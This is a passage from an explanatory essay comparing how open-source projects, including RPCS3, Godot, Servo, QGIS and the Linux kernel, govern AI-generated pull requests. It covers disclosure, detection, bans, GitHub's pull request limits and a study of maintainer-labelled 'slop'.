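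Proof of AI use would reveal little about quality anyway. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the share of GitHub pull requests that AI agents first drafted rose from 17% in March to over 40% in September. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), which its publisher labels as AI-generated, cites GitHub data showing that in September developers merged about 90% of pull requests involving agents within two weeks, compared with 86% of the rest. Many of the agents may have been working in their users' own repositories, where merging is easy, so the comparison doesn't show that strangers' AI code is good.

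RPCS3's maintainers can reject a bad patch because it breaks a game or because the contributor can't explain it, whether or not AI wrote the code. They need to know where the code came from only if they want to punish someone for hiding its origin, which is also the accusation they are least able to prove.

### What maintainers label as slop

In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, published in November 2026, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose examined how maintainers across GitHub make these judgments. They searched 10,000 popular, mature repositories for pull requests with "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam" in the title, because maintainers often rename submissions they consider slop. They also searched for labels containing terms such as "slop", "ai-pr" or "rejected ai".

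The search ran to the end of July 2026 and found 1,959 pull requests. One researcher checked them all and removed 173 false matches, such as those where "slop" had an unrelated meaning. The remaining 1,786 came from 76 repositories.

The earliest pull request of this kind dates from July 2024, and for about a year contributors opened no more than five a month. They then opened 13 in September 2025, 50 in October and 62 in January 2026. The monthly count peaked at 342 in May 2026, the month of RPCS3's complaint, and stayed almost as high in June (327) and July (335). In May, 14 repositories received their first such pull request, more than in any other month.

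This timing makes the RPCS3 team's report of a rise more believable. But the study covers only slop that maintainers call slop, and Raskin and colleagues warn that part of the increase may reflect wider use of the term.

Of these pull requests, 97.9% were closed without being merged, half of those within about six and a half hours. Maintainers merged only 11. In a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools, developers had merged about 85%.

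The median slop pull request, however, contained one commit and changed two files, the same as in the older study. Two-thirds of the slop pull requests linked to an existing issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or request. Maintainers can therefore consider a patch slop even if it is small, neat and responds to a real bug report.

Contributors disclosed AI use from the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. They protested in 4.1% of cases, by questioning the decision, denying that they had used AI, asking maintainers to reopen the pull request, or insulting them.

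The researchers also sorted the reasons maintainers gave for labelling or closing the pull requests. The table lists the most common ones and a few others that relate to detection. A pull request can have several reasons, and the last column leaves out the two repositories with the most cases.

| Maintainers' reason | All repositories | Without the top two |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
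| Breach of the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI", with no further reason | 117 | 79 |
| Changes had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Breach of other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Fix didn't solve the problem | 64 | 56 |
| Failed build | 42 | 40 |
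| Explicit trace of an AI tool | 7 | 5 |

Raskin and colleagues counted 439 pull requests for which maintainers gave no reason. That is about a quarter of the pull requests they could still read, although they write that maintainers gave no reason in most cases. Without the top two repositories, the share is about a tenth.

Maintainers cited an explicit trace of AI, such as a commit signed by an AI tool, in only seven cases. They were far more likely to say just that the code looked AI-generated, and bots gave that reason another 54 times. Some of these maintainers may have had better evidence that they didn't write down. Still, other maintainers evidently rely on their impression of the code, as the RPCS3 team does.

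About 42% of the sample comes from the top two repositories, Transformers (Hugging Face's library of AI models, with 454 pull requests) and Click (a Python toolkit for command-line programs, with 291). The overall figures therefore depend heavily on the habits of those two teams.

Nobody checked whether AI had written the code, which is a more serious limit for judging detection. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have applied the label to poor work by inexperienced people. The low rate of protest reassures them somewhat, but a beginner accused of submitting slop on a first attempt may leave without protesting. Some of those who did protest never denied using AI. The 4.1% protest rate is therefore a poor estimate of false accusations and could be too high or too low.

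The study also misses slop that maintainers closed without using one of the search terms, so 76 affected repositories out of 10,000 is a minimum. The paper's text doesn't mention RPCS3, and the full list of repositories is part of a replication package that the researchers cite as "to be uploaded", so it is unknown whether RPCS3 is on the list. Complaints on X wouldn't have put RPCS3 on it, because the search covered only titles and labels on GitHub.

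### When it pays to hide AI use

Suppose a contributor has written a patch with an LLM and cares only about their own time. Disclosure costs them something, because they may face more questions, a slower review or a greater chance of rejection. If they stay silent, they risk a ban. Let *p* be the chance that the team detects the AI use, *B* the cost of a ban and *D* the loss from disclosing. Hiding the AI use pays when

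*p* × *B* < *D*.

In an invented example, disclosing AI use takes a contributor 2 hours, and a ban loses them the equivalent of 10 hours, including the lost patch. If the team bans on the first offence and detects 30% of hidden AI use, hiding it loses the contributor 3 hours on average, so disclosing is better for them. Below a detection rate of 20%, hiding it is better for them. A careful programmer whose AI code has only a 5% chance of detection loses half an hour on average by hiding it, and so has no selfish reason to disclose.

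If the team bans only for repeated violations, as in the README, it closes the pull request the first time it detects hidden AI use, and the contributor loses the 4 hours they put into the patch. At a 30% detection rate, that is an average loss of 1.2 hours, less than the 2 hours lost by disclosing, so a selfish contributor would hide the AI use. After one closure, the next detection would bring a ban. The average loss from hiding AI use then goes back to 3 hours, so the same contributor would start disclosing it.

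A ban for repeated violations would do little to deter people who send only one pull request, because it would never apply to them. Such people seem to be common. The pull requests in the study by Raskin and colleagues came from 1,074 authors, and the median author had only one across all the repositories, though one person had 52.

A ban may not matter much to such people either. They may not have planned to return, and they can open a new account if they change their minds. The threat affects regular contributors most because they would lose a reputation built over years, though they probably need deterring least.

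The weaker deterrent does protect innocent people. If maintainers wrongly suspect 10% of handwritten patches, an immediate ban would shut out one in ten honest newcomers on their first attempt. Under the README's rule, they would lose a patch but could come back. Two false accusations against the same person should be rarer. The rate would be 1% if the accusations were independent, but they wouldn't be, because a beginner whose style looks like an LLM's today will probably write much the same way next week.

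A first closure can also work as a warning to people who never read the README. Godot's developers are stricter and already ban contributors automatically from the project's repository for using autonomous agents or vibe coding (Godot Engine, 2026). Because detection is uncertain, the README's more patient approach seems better for RPCS3, at least when the only evidence is a maintainer's impression.

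The team could also make disclosure less burdensome. If disclosing took the contributor in the example 1 hour instead of 2, it would take less time than the average of 1.2 hours lost to a closure, and even a first-time contributor would do better to disclose. The promise not to ban people who disclose helps, but the public mockery of "AI bros" probably makes contributors less willing to do so.

Contributors don't actually calculate their expected losses in hours, and many would disclose simply because the team asked. The calculation applies best to the people the threats were aimed at, who will put their own convenience first.

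### Requiring proof of testing

The team could require the logs or game recordings suggested earlier before reviewing a pull request, instead of trying to detect AI. The browser extension Refined GitHub has a similar rule. Its bot closes pull requests that lack proof of testing and asks human contributors to add a screenshot or video.

Pipeline Mag argues more generally that projects should close pull requests for reasons anyone can check, such as a failed build, a duplicate, missing verification, or work on an issue that belongs to somebody else. Maintainers gave these four reasons 200 times in the study by Raskin and colleagues. These account for at most 11% of the sample. The share of slop that would fail such checks is probably higher, because many pull requests closed without explanation may have had the same faults.

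Honest newcomers would bear some of the burden. They would need the game, and a Mac for a macOS fix. Somebody who finds an obvious mistake by reading the code might have neither. In those cases, the team could accept an open request for testers, as it does from its own developers. It could ask for nothing when the change only corrects a spelling mistake.

The rule would still be fairer than judging style, because a newcomer can satisfy it by doing something useful, whereas nobody can prove that they wrote a function by hand.

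### Shared ban lists

A GamingOnLinux reader proposed a three-strikes system that would count slop across all participating projects and let maintainers choose whether to apply the resulting bans. The reader admitted that opening a new account is trivial but still expected the system to work, reasoning that people send slop mainly to build a reputation and fill in the green squares that mark their active days on GitHub, and a new account would start with neither.

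That may be true of people padding a CV, but it is less convincing for someone who just wants a favourite game to run, because a new account works just as well for that.

The study by Raskin and colleagues also suggests that a three-strikes rule would catch few people. At least three-quarters of those with flagged pull requests had no more than two, even across every repository in the sample. The rule would catch the most prolific, who cause a disproportionate share of the work. However, the count leaves out projects that don't label slop, so there may be more repeat offenders than it shows.

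A shared list could seriously harm newcomers. A single false accusation at RPCS3 means a lost patch, but a shared list would spread the accusation to projects whose maintainers had never seen the code. Unlike a well-known developer, who could find people to vouch for them, a beginner might have no other work to point to. Because most slop labels rest on weak evidence, it would also be hard to disprove a malicious allegation, which another GamingOnLinux reader feared.

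A shared list would need at least a record of the evidence, a way to appeal and an expiry date for each strike. Somebody would have to manage the list and judge disputes, and volunteers who are short of time for reviews are unlikely to want the extra work.

Some projects keep lists of trusted contributors instead of banned ones. Raskin and colleagues mention systems in which an existing member has to vouch for new contributors before they can take part. This avoids calling anyone a cheat, but a newcomer who knows nobody in the project has to find a sponsor before anyone will look at their code.

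### GitHub's limits on pull requests

GitHub's own tools control how much people can submit, regardless of how they wrote it. In February 2026, GitHub (2026) introduced settings that let projects disable pull requests or accept them only from people with write access. These settings would stop slop from strangers, but they would also stop every newcomer's pull request.

The June update was milder, letting projects limit how many pull requests a person without write access can have open at once (GitHub, 2026). Somebody who reaches the limit has to close one or wait for one to be merged before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, administrators have been able to set one limit for all of an organisation's repositories, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

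GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that pull requests opened by an AI agent count towards its user's limit. GitHub expects people to choose their best work when they can submit only a few changes at a time. Nicholas Tindle, who helps maintain the AI agent project AutoGPT, says in the article that the limits have made the team want to review pull requests again. The article promotes GitHub's own feature and includes no figures on how much slop the limits prevented.

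Projects on GitHub can limit each user to anywhere from 1 to 1,000 open pull requests. In *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, Choinière (2026) chose a limit of 20 for GRASS, a program for working with maps and geographic data. Choinière wanted a limit that would stop one person from flooding the project but wouldn't bother existing contributors. Choinière also left the list of exemptions empty so that the limit would still apply if somebody hijacked a trusted contributor's account.

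A limit of 20 pull requests per person would hardly help RPCS3's one main macOS tester. A limit of two would stop one person from submitting many random patches at once, but it wouldn't stop a hundred strangers from submitting one bad patch each. GitHub also acknowledges that a limit in one repository doesn't stop people who send pull requests to hundreds of projects, and says it is exploring ways to catch them.

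Most newcomers wouldn't notice a limit of two, because they start with a single fix. It would hurt an enthusiastic beginner with five small, sound fixes, especially if the first two wait weeks for a Mac test. The beginner could keep the other three as drafts, but people might not look at them.

On 28 October 2026, according to Pipeline Mag, GitHub began letting maintainers automatically exempt anyone whose account is old enough or who has had enough pull requests merged in the repository. GitHub had already announced plans for such exemptions.

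Account age is a poor test for deciding whose pull requests RPCS3 should limit. A student who joined GitHub last week to fix one game would face the limit, while somebody with a ten-year-old account could send unlimited slop. The number of merged pull requests is a better test because it reflects work that RPCS3's own maintainers have accepted. If the threshold were one, a newcomer might escape the limit with a trivial correction and then submit a lot of slop, but by then the maintainers would have a record of repeated violations and wouldn't need to prove that an LLM wrote any of it.

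## How other projects drew the line

RPCS3's team tolerates AI-written code from contributors who understand it and disclose its source. Other open-source teams handled similar submissions differently in 2026. Some allow much less AI, the Linux kernel's developers allow more, and PlayStation 5 emulator developers have few settled rules.

### PPSSPP's more permissive copy

The developers of PPSSPP, a PlayStation Portable emulator, adapted RPCS3's rules in May 2026 and kept most of the wording. PPSSPP contributors must also "fully own and understand" their code and communicate for themselves. The developers want the same disclosure in pull requests that agents open.

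PPSSPP's most useful change is the word "coding". Its developers permit AI for "research, coding and reverse engineering", so contributors know the rules allow LLM-drafted patches. RPCS3 contributors have to work that out from the team's replies on X.

PPSSPP's developers also left out the paragraph that complains about slop and warns of bans. The only penalty they mention is closing a pull request that lacks a disclosure. GitHub still lets them block people who repeatedly cause trouble, as it does for every project. A nervous beginner who reads the rules may find PPSSPP more welcoming.

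The RPCS3 and PPSSPP teams may both close an undisclosed pull request without review, but PPSSPP's developers promise to leave a comment when they do. The comment tells the contributor that the disclosure was missing. Without it, a beginner might conclude that the code was bad, or might open the same pull request again. RPCS3's team could do the same with a saved reply, which takes seconds to post.

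PPSSPP's developers also copied RPCS3's narrow disclosure rule. Its gap matters more at PPSSPP because a person can have an LLM write a whole patch with the developers' explicit permission, then avoid having to disclose it by opening the pull request by hand. The developers don't give reasons for their changes.

### What Godot forbids and allows

In February 2026, the project manager of the game engine Godot complained publicly about AI-generated pull requests. In June, the project's guidelines were still close to RPCS3's. In *Tightening AI submission policy?*, a message to the developers of the mapping program QGIS, Dawson (2026) quotes a clause from the guidelines headed "Contribute only what you understand". It required contributors to be ready to explain their code to a maintainer and to disclose any part they hadn't fully written. It also covered code copied from elsewhere and other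 people's ideas.

About a week after that message, the Godot Foundation announced stricter rules. They require all code to be "human authored" and forbid using AI to generate "substantial pieces of code". They permit AI for "menial things", such as code completion, find and replace, or writing a search pattern, and anyone who uses AI to write code in any capacity must disclose it. *Slay the Spire 2 engine creators will allow only 'human-authored' code* (Barovic, 2026) called the rules a ban on AI, though they allow these minor uses.

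A Godot contributor can submit a few generated lines. A 200-line patch from an LLM would break Godot's rules even if the contributor disclosed it and could explain every line. RPCS3's team would probably review the same patch.

Godot's maintainers also refuse to read AI-generated text in issues, proposals and pull requests, but they accept machine translation if a human wrote the original. A contributor can therefore write in Portuguese and submit a machine translation, while RPCS3's rules do not make clear whether this is allowed. Barovic's summary mentions a complete ban on AI in communication and omits the translation exception.

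Another of Godot's new rules applies whether or not a contributor used AI. People with three or fewer merged pull requests must start with bug fixes and documentation, and they need a maintainer's permission to submit new features or significant refactoring. A maintainer can check this from the contributor's record, without guessing whether AI wrote the code. At RPCS3, a similar rule would stop a new contributor from submitting a rewrite of the SPU recompiler without permission, but it wouldn't stop the small, plausible bug fixes that take up much of the Mac tester's time.

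Godot's reasons overlap with RPCS3's because both projects have too few reviewers for the growing number of pull requests. Godot's announcement also gives a reason that isn't in RPCS3's README. Reviewers put up with tedious work partly because they are teaching a possible future maintainer, and they find it demoralizing when their feedback goes to "a machine", an LLM that doesn't learn from comments on a pull request.

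The person using the LLM can learn from the review comment, though, if they think about it. Godot's maintainers write that they can't trust heavy AI users to understand their code well enough to fix it. The experiments on comprehension partly support this view, but they found average differences, and some AI users understand their code well. Godot's rule excludes those people too, but it means reviewers don't have to question each contributor to find out whether they understand their code.

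### Servo's ban and the dispute at QGIS

The developers of Servo, a web browser engine, ban generated content in code, documentation, issues, comments and all other contributions. The ban applies to the output of LLMs and "other probabilistic tools", so it covers even a function suggested by an AI-powered editor. Open Source Says No, a website that catalogues such bans, confirmed on 12 October 2026 that the rule was still in force.

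Servo's developers describe almost the same problem as RPCS3's team. Contributors sent in large amounts of plausible code that didn't work. They didn't understand the code and often hadn't tested it. Servo's developers also worry that generated code may be incorrect or insecure even when it seems to run. Unlike RPCS3's team, they decided to refuse all AI-generated submissions.

That decision was controversial within Servo. In 2025, the project's technical steering committee voted for two proposals to relax the ban. In *generative ai in servo* (2025), a committee member who had helped write the ban called the vote a mistake and objected that the committee had asked for community feedback only afterwards. The member argued that Servo had built a modern browser engine at a fraction of its rivals' cost through good tools, documentation and an active community, and could carry on without generative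 AI. RPCS3's team made a similar argument about its playable games, but neither project's past success shows what AI could add.

QGIS developers argued for months over how strict to be. In January 2026 they were discussing a "human in the loop" policy, which would let people use AI tools but require them to review the results. Troxel (2026), in *"Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions*, proposed instead that nobody submit LLM-generated code or discussion to any QGIS forum. Troxel thought that requiring people to review their LLM's work wouldn't make them do it, and had once received empty, LLM-written replies after commenting on a patch in another project.

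QGIS adopted the milder policy as QGIS Enhancement Proposal (QEP) 408. *qep 408 ai tool policy* says that AI shifts effort "from the implementor to the reviewer". Maintainers who suspect a violation can paste in a standard reply that asks why the change is valuable enough to review and suggests making it smaller, simpler or more useful. A contributor can act on this advice whether or not the suspicion was right, so a mistaken accusation does less harm than a ban would.

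Some developers soon wanted stricter rules. At the end of March, Dawson's *Floating an idea* (2026) suggested blocking AI contributions from everyone outside the core team. In June, after a conflict over AI in the community of the mapping database PostGIS, Dawson recommended the rules of GDAL, a library for reading and writing geographic data. Another QGIS proposal, QEP 428, would ban AI contributions entirely. It is unclear whether QGIS has adopted it, so QEP 408 remains the project's last confirmed policy.

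GDAL's rules come close to banning LLMs, but contributors may use one for autocompletion or for mechanical refactoring that an ordinary, predictable program could also do. Renaming a function in 40 files would qualify, because it has one right result that a conventional tool could produce, but fixing a freeze in a game would not. The policy in effect makes a rule of the RPCS3 team's remark about how good programmers use LLMs.

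### Whether a ban is simpler

The best argument for a ban is that it's immediately clear. Servo's contributors don't have to decide whether 20 generated lines are substantial, and its reviewers don't have to find out how well a contributor understands them. RPCS3's maintainers do have to check that understanding, and asking contributors about their code takes up some of the time the team wants to save.

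Critics reply that a ban replaces one set of difficult cases with another. In the QGIS discussion, a participant signing as Martin asked whether a "no AI" rule would let people use an LLM to brainstorm a design, build a prototype for inspiration, check their code for bugs, or improve the tone of their reviews.

Most of these cases become easier if a project bans generated material instead of the use of AI. Under Troxel's proposal, people could brainstorm with an LLM or have it look for bugs, as long as they didn't submit anything it wrote. The prototype is harder to judge, because much of it might end up in the finished patch. As for tone, in *Tightening AI submission policy?* another participant would allow grammar correction and straight translation, because they don't change the meaning and banning them would exclude people who aren't fluent in English. A sensible ban therefore still requires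 some judgment, though less than RPCS3's rules do.

Bans on AI contributions vary a good deal. Open Source Says No listed 22 of them in November 2026. For stb, a set of small C and C++ libraries, the developers refuse even bug reports that an AI has analysed. The developers of pdfcpu, a tool for PDF files, reject only work "created substantially by AI tools", which again raises the question of how much AI use is too much. The ban at Meilisearch, a search engine, covers contributions from outsiders, so its own staff may presumably use AI. A curated list of add-ons for Anthropic's AI model Claude also refuses AI-assisted pull requests, because so many people were sending them.

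QEMU is the closest comparison to RPCS3, since it also emulates one kind of computer on another. Its developers decline contributions that they believe contain or derive from AI-generated content. Reviewers therefore have to judge how someone wrote the code, and they may be wrong. One user in the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* thought a complete ban was impossible for the same reason, and asked how anyone would be able to tell.

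A ban can still help if enough people obey it voluntarily. Suppose a project would otherwise receive 30 AI-written patches, with 10 sound ones from 10 careful contributors and 20 pieces of slop from 20 careless ones. If 8 of the careful contributors obey a ban but only 5 of the careless ones do, reviewers avoid 5 pieces of slop and the project loses up to 8 sound patches. If 16 of the careless contributors obey, reviewers avoid 16 pieces for the same loss. Some careful contributors might write their patches by hand instead, which would reduce the loss.

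The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on who is contributing. A ban suits a project whose careless contributors mean well and didn't realise they were causing trouble. It does little to stop the people RPCS3's team described, who are already sending random patches to see what gets through.

Some projects have a separate, legal reason for their bans. elementary's *Generative AI Policy*, which covers a Linux-based operating system, cites the risk that nobody can claim copyright in generated work and the difficulty of ensuring it respects other people's licences. Checking a patch for bugs doesn't remove either problem. For example, an LLM could reproduce a working function from a program with an incompatible licence.

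Martin objected that QGIS relies on more than 50 outside libraries, so keeping AI-generated code out of the finished program would require all of them to have the same ban. RPCS3 also depends on outside code, including LLVM and SDL. This is a good argument against a ban meant to keep the entire program AI-free, but it is weaker against a ban meant only to limit a project's own legal risk, because each library's developers choose and license their own code.

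Disclosure offers some protection here that a ban doesn't. If people ignore a ban, the project ends up with AI-generated code and no record of it. Disclosure would provide that record, though it wouldn't make the code lawful.

### Accountability in the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's developers let people use AI and hold the submitter responsible for the result. *AI Coding Assistants*, part of the kernel's documentation, requires a human to review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, and add a "Signed-off-by" line. By adding that line, the person certifies under the Developer Certificate of Origin that they have the right to submit the code.

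AI agents may not add the line or send anything themselves. This is clearer than RPCS3's rule against agents "acting autonomously", because it's obvious which steps a person must take. A careless person can still take them without reading the patch, but their own name will be on the certificate.

The documentation also includes a procedure for agents that look for bugs. An agent should try to build a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. Otherwise it has to write a fix, test it, and state what it couldn't build or test, because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports. RPCS3's team asks people for much the same information about their testing, but it doesn't give agents any such instructions. The Hacker News commenter who wanted projects to guide people's agents was suggesting something like this.

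Until October 2026, kernel contributors also had to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. In July, at least one maintainer was removing these tags before applying patches, according to Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*. In the same debate, another developer, Vlastimil Babka, called the requirement unenforceable because people could just deny using AI (see the reply in that thread by Stoakes, 2026, in *coding-assistants*).

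About 30 Linux kernel developers agreed to drop the tag for disclosing AI use at their Maintainers Summit in Prague on 8 October. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives low compliance as the main reason. Of 18,533 changes in the Linux 7.3 cycle, only 1,884 had the tag. Some contributors didn't know about the rule, and others feared a backlash. Dave Airlie, a maintainer at the summit, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use LLMs.

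If Airlie's guess also holds for changes, and AI helped with 90% of them, only about one in nine AI-assisted changes would have the tag. About 89% of the untagged changes would also be AI-assisted, so reviewers would learn almost nothing from a missing tag. The true share is probably lower, since people who use LLMs don't use them for every patch, but even at 50%, nearly half of the untagged changes would involve AI.

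By early November, the tag had disappeared from the documentation, but Slashdot's headline, *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), overstates the change. Under the kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should disclose which tools they used, which parts of the patch the tools affected, and how they tested the result. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that these guidelines would remain. Summit participants suggested putting the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches.

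The kernel's guidelines go further than RPCS3's in some ways. They cover machine-translated changelogs and ask for the prompts when a few of them generated most of the code. They exempt spelling corrections, simple completion and mechanical renaming. Each maintainer may treat a generated patch like any other, demand more testing, review it later than human work, or reject it outright, so how freely a contributor can use AI depends on the maintainer.

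LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that moving disclosure out of the permanent record will make it impossible to tell whether an LLM wrote a defective piece of code. It adds that hiding which parts are AI-generated will make the kernel's licence, the GPL, unenforceable in the United States, because a copyright claim there has to separate human work from AI output.

The claim about tracing faults is reasonable, but the legal one is too strong. The official guidance that LPAR quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a partly generated work, and much of the kernel's code is older than LLMs. A missing record would make some copyright claims harder to prove, but it wouldn't make the whole licence worthless. RPCS3 also uses the GPL, and its disclosures normally stay on GitHub with the pull request, so its team could more easily separate AI-generated code from human-written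 code.

### Judging the code and ignoring the tool

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued for open permission in October after another kernel developer, Laurent Pinchart, defended clear rules on AI. Torvalds called telling people not to use AI for certain tasks "idiotic". Linuxiac reports that he sarcastically proposed banning compilers too, so that developers would have to write assembly code to prove they understood their programs. He expects people to understand what they submit and doesn't think their choice of tools shows whether they do.

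Much of this agrees with RPCS3's rules, since RPCS3's team also asks contributors to understand the code they submit. Torvalds and the team differ on whether reviewers benefit from knowing how a patch was written. Torvalds's view has the advantage that maintainers hold handwritten and generated patches to the same standard and don't have to accuse anyone of using AI.

LLMs differ from compilers in ways that weaken the comparison. A programmer who uses a compiler keeps the original source code, which other developers also read, and fixes faults there. An LLM's patch becomes source code that everyone has to maintain. A mature compiler also translates the same code the same way every time and rarely gets it wrong, so reviewers don't usually have to check its output as they do an LLM's.

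Pinchart argued that a project needs clear expectations even if some people ignore them. Torvalds replied in January that documentation would never solve the slop problem, because people who send slop don't label it. Both are right about different contributors, since a written rule can guide a beginner who wants to behave well but won't stop someone who doesn't care.

Torvalds's own work shows what allowing AI-generated code can achieve when a project has good reviewers. In October he submitted 10 patches to speed up the kernel when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the benchmarks himself. One artificial benchmark ran 23 times as fast, though he expected a much smaller gain in real programs. Reviewers then found a race condition and raised concerns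 about how the code frees memory, and another developer who knew the problem took over the work.

The kernel patch had a race condition even though its author was one of the most experienced programmers in the field and had disclosed his use of AI. Specialist reviewers caught it, whereas RPCS3's macOS build depends on one main tester.

The kernel's developers also use AI to help review patches. In *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, Posch (2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget for running several leading models on each patch to filter out invented faults. About five in six of the policies that Hora and colleagues found permit AI contributions, although Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted them.

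The Linux kernel's results in November were mixed. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reported that BPF, the part of the kernel that safely runs small programs inside it, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. Maintainers have less to do when people's agents fix the bugs they find instead of only reporting them. But Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that a reviewer had quit the work because of the time lost to AI slop, and expected the problem to get worse. This happened even though Linux has far more money and reviewers than RPCS3.

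### PlayStation 5 emulators with few settled rules

Even with the kernel's open permission, maintainers can refuse a patch. In autumn 2026, many people working on PlayStation 5 emulators avoided that review by changing their own forks. According to Fenlon, the emulator SharpEmu had more than 500 forks by early October and the newer AnyPS5 had more than 275, in addition to hundreds of forks of KytyPS5. Older emulators can have thousands, as Fenlon points out, so these numbers are striking mainly because the projects are so young.

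SharpEmu progressed quickly. Its lead developer announced accurate graphics in a game that had shown only a yellow screen a week or two earlier. Fenlon attributes much of this speed to AI, but the console also helps. Because the PlayStation 5 is so similar to a PC, developers mainly have to translate its system calls, the requests a game makes to the console's software. RPCS3's developers couldn't expect the same speed just by relaxing their rules.

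Combining these forks can be difficult. One person's agent might make *Demon's Souls* faster by skipping a wait between two threads, while another's fix for *Wolverine* depends on that wait. Each fork runs its own game, but merging the forks could break one of the games. Someone who understands both changes would then have to find a solution that works for both, and the people who made the forks may not be able to help.

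Fenlon found it hard to tell whether the work in these forks was improving the main emulators. Participants on the projects' Discord server blamed poor coordination as well as AI. One said that people had little guidance on what to do and so worked in different directions, and another wanted leadership and a chain of command. RPCS3 has experienced leaders who receive patches they don't want, while these newer projects have plenty of people with AI agents but too few who can decide what belongs in the emulator.

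Rules like RPCS3's would help with part of this. If contributors had to explain a change and name the games they tested, a maintainer could see sooner which forks were worth merging. Banning AI would probably have slowed the early work a lot, and people could have continued in their forks anyway.

### The rules side by side

The table includes GDAL to show a near-ban, and leaves out the PlayStation 5 emulators because they have no settled rules to compare.

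| Project | Permitted use of AI | Disclosure | Agents | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPCS3 | Research and reverse engineering; in practice, also code the contributor understands | Generated parts and human testing, if an agent or tool opened the pull request | May open pull requests with disclosure; a person must communicate | Possible closure; ban for repeated violations |
| PPSSPP | Research, coding and reverse engineering | Same as RPCS3 | Same as RPCS3 | Possible closure, with a comment |
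| Godot | Menial help; no substantial generated code | Any AI used to write code | No autonomous agents | Automatic ban for agents or vibe coding |
| GDAL | Autocompletion and mechanical refactoring | All LLM use | None | Maintainers may close or ignore unlabelled, long-winded work |
| Servo | No generated content | Not relevant | No generated content | Refusal of the contribution |
| Linux kernel | Any, if a person understands the result and takes responsibility | Tools, affected parts and testing; no tag | May prepare patches but not sign or send them | Maintainers may reject without detailed review |
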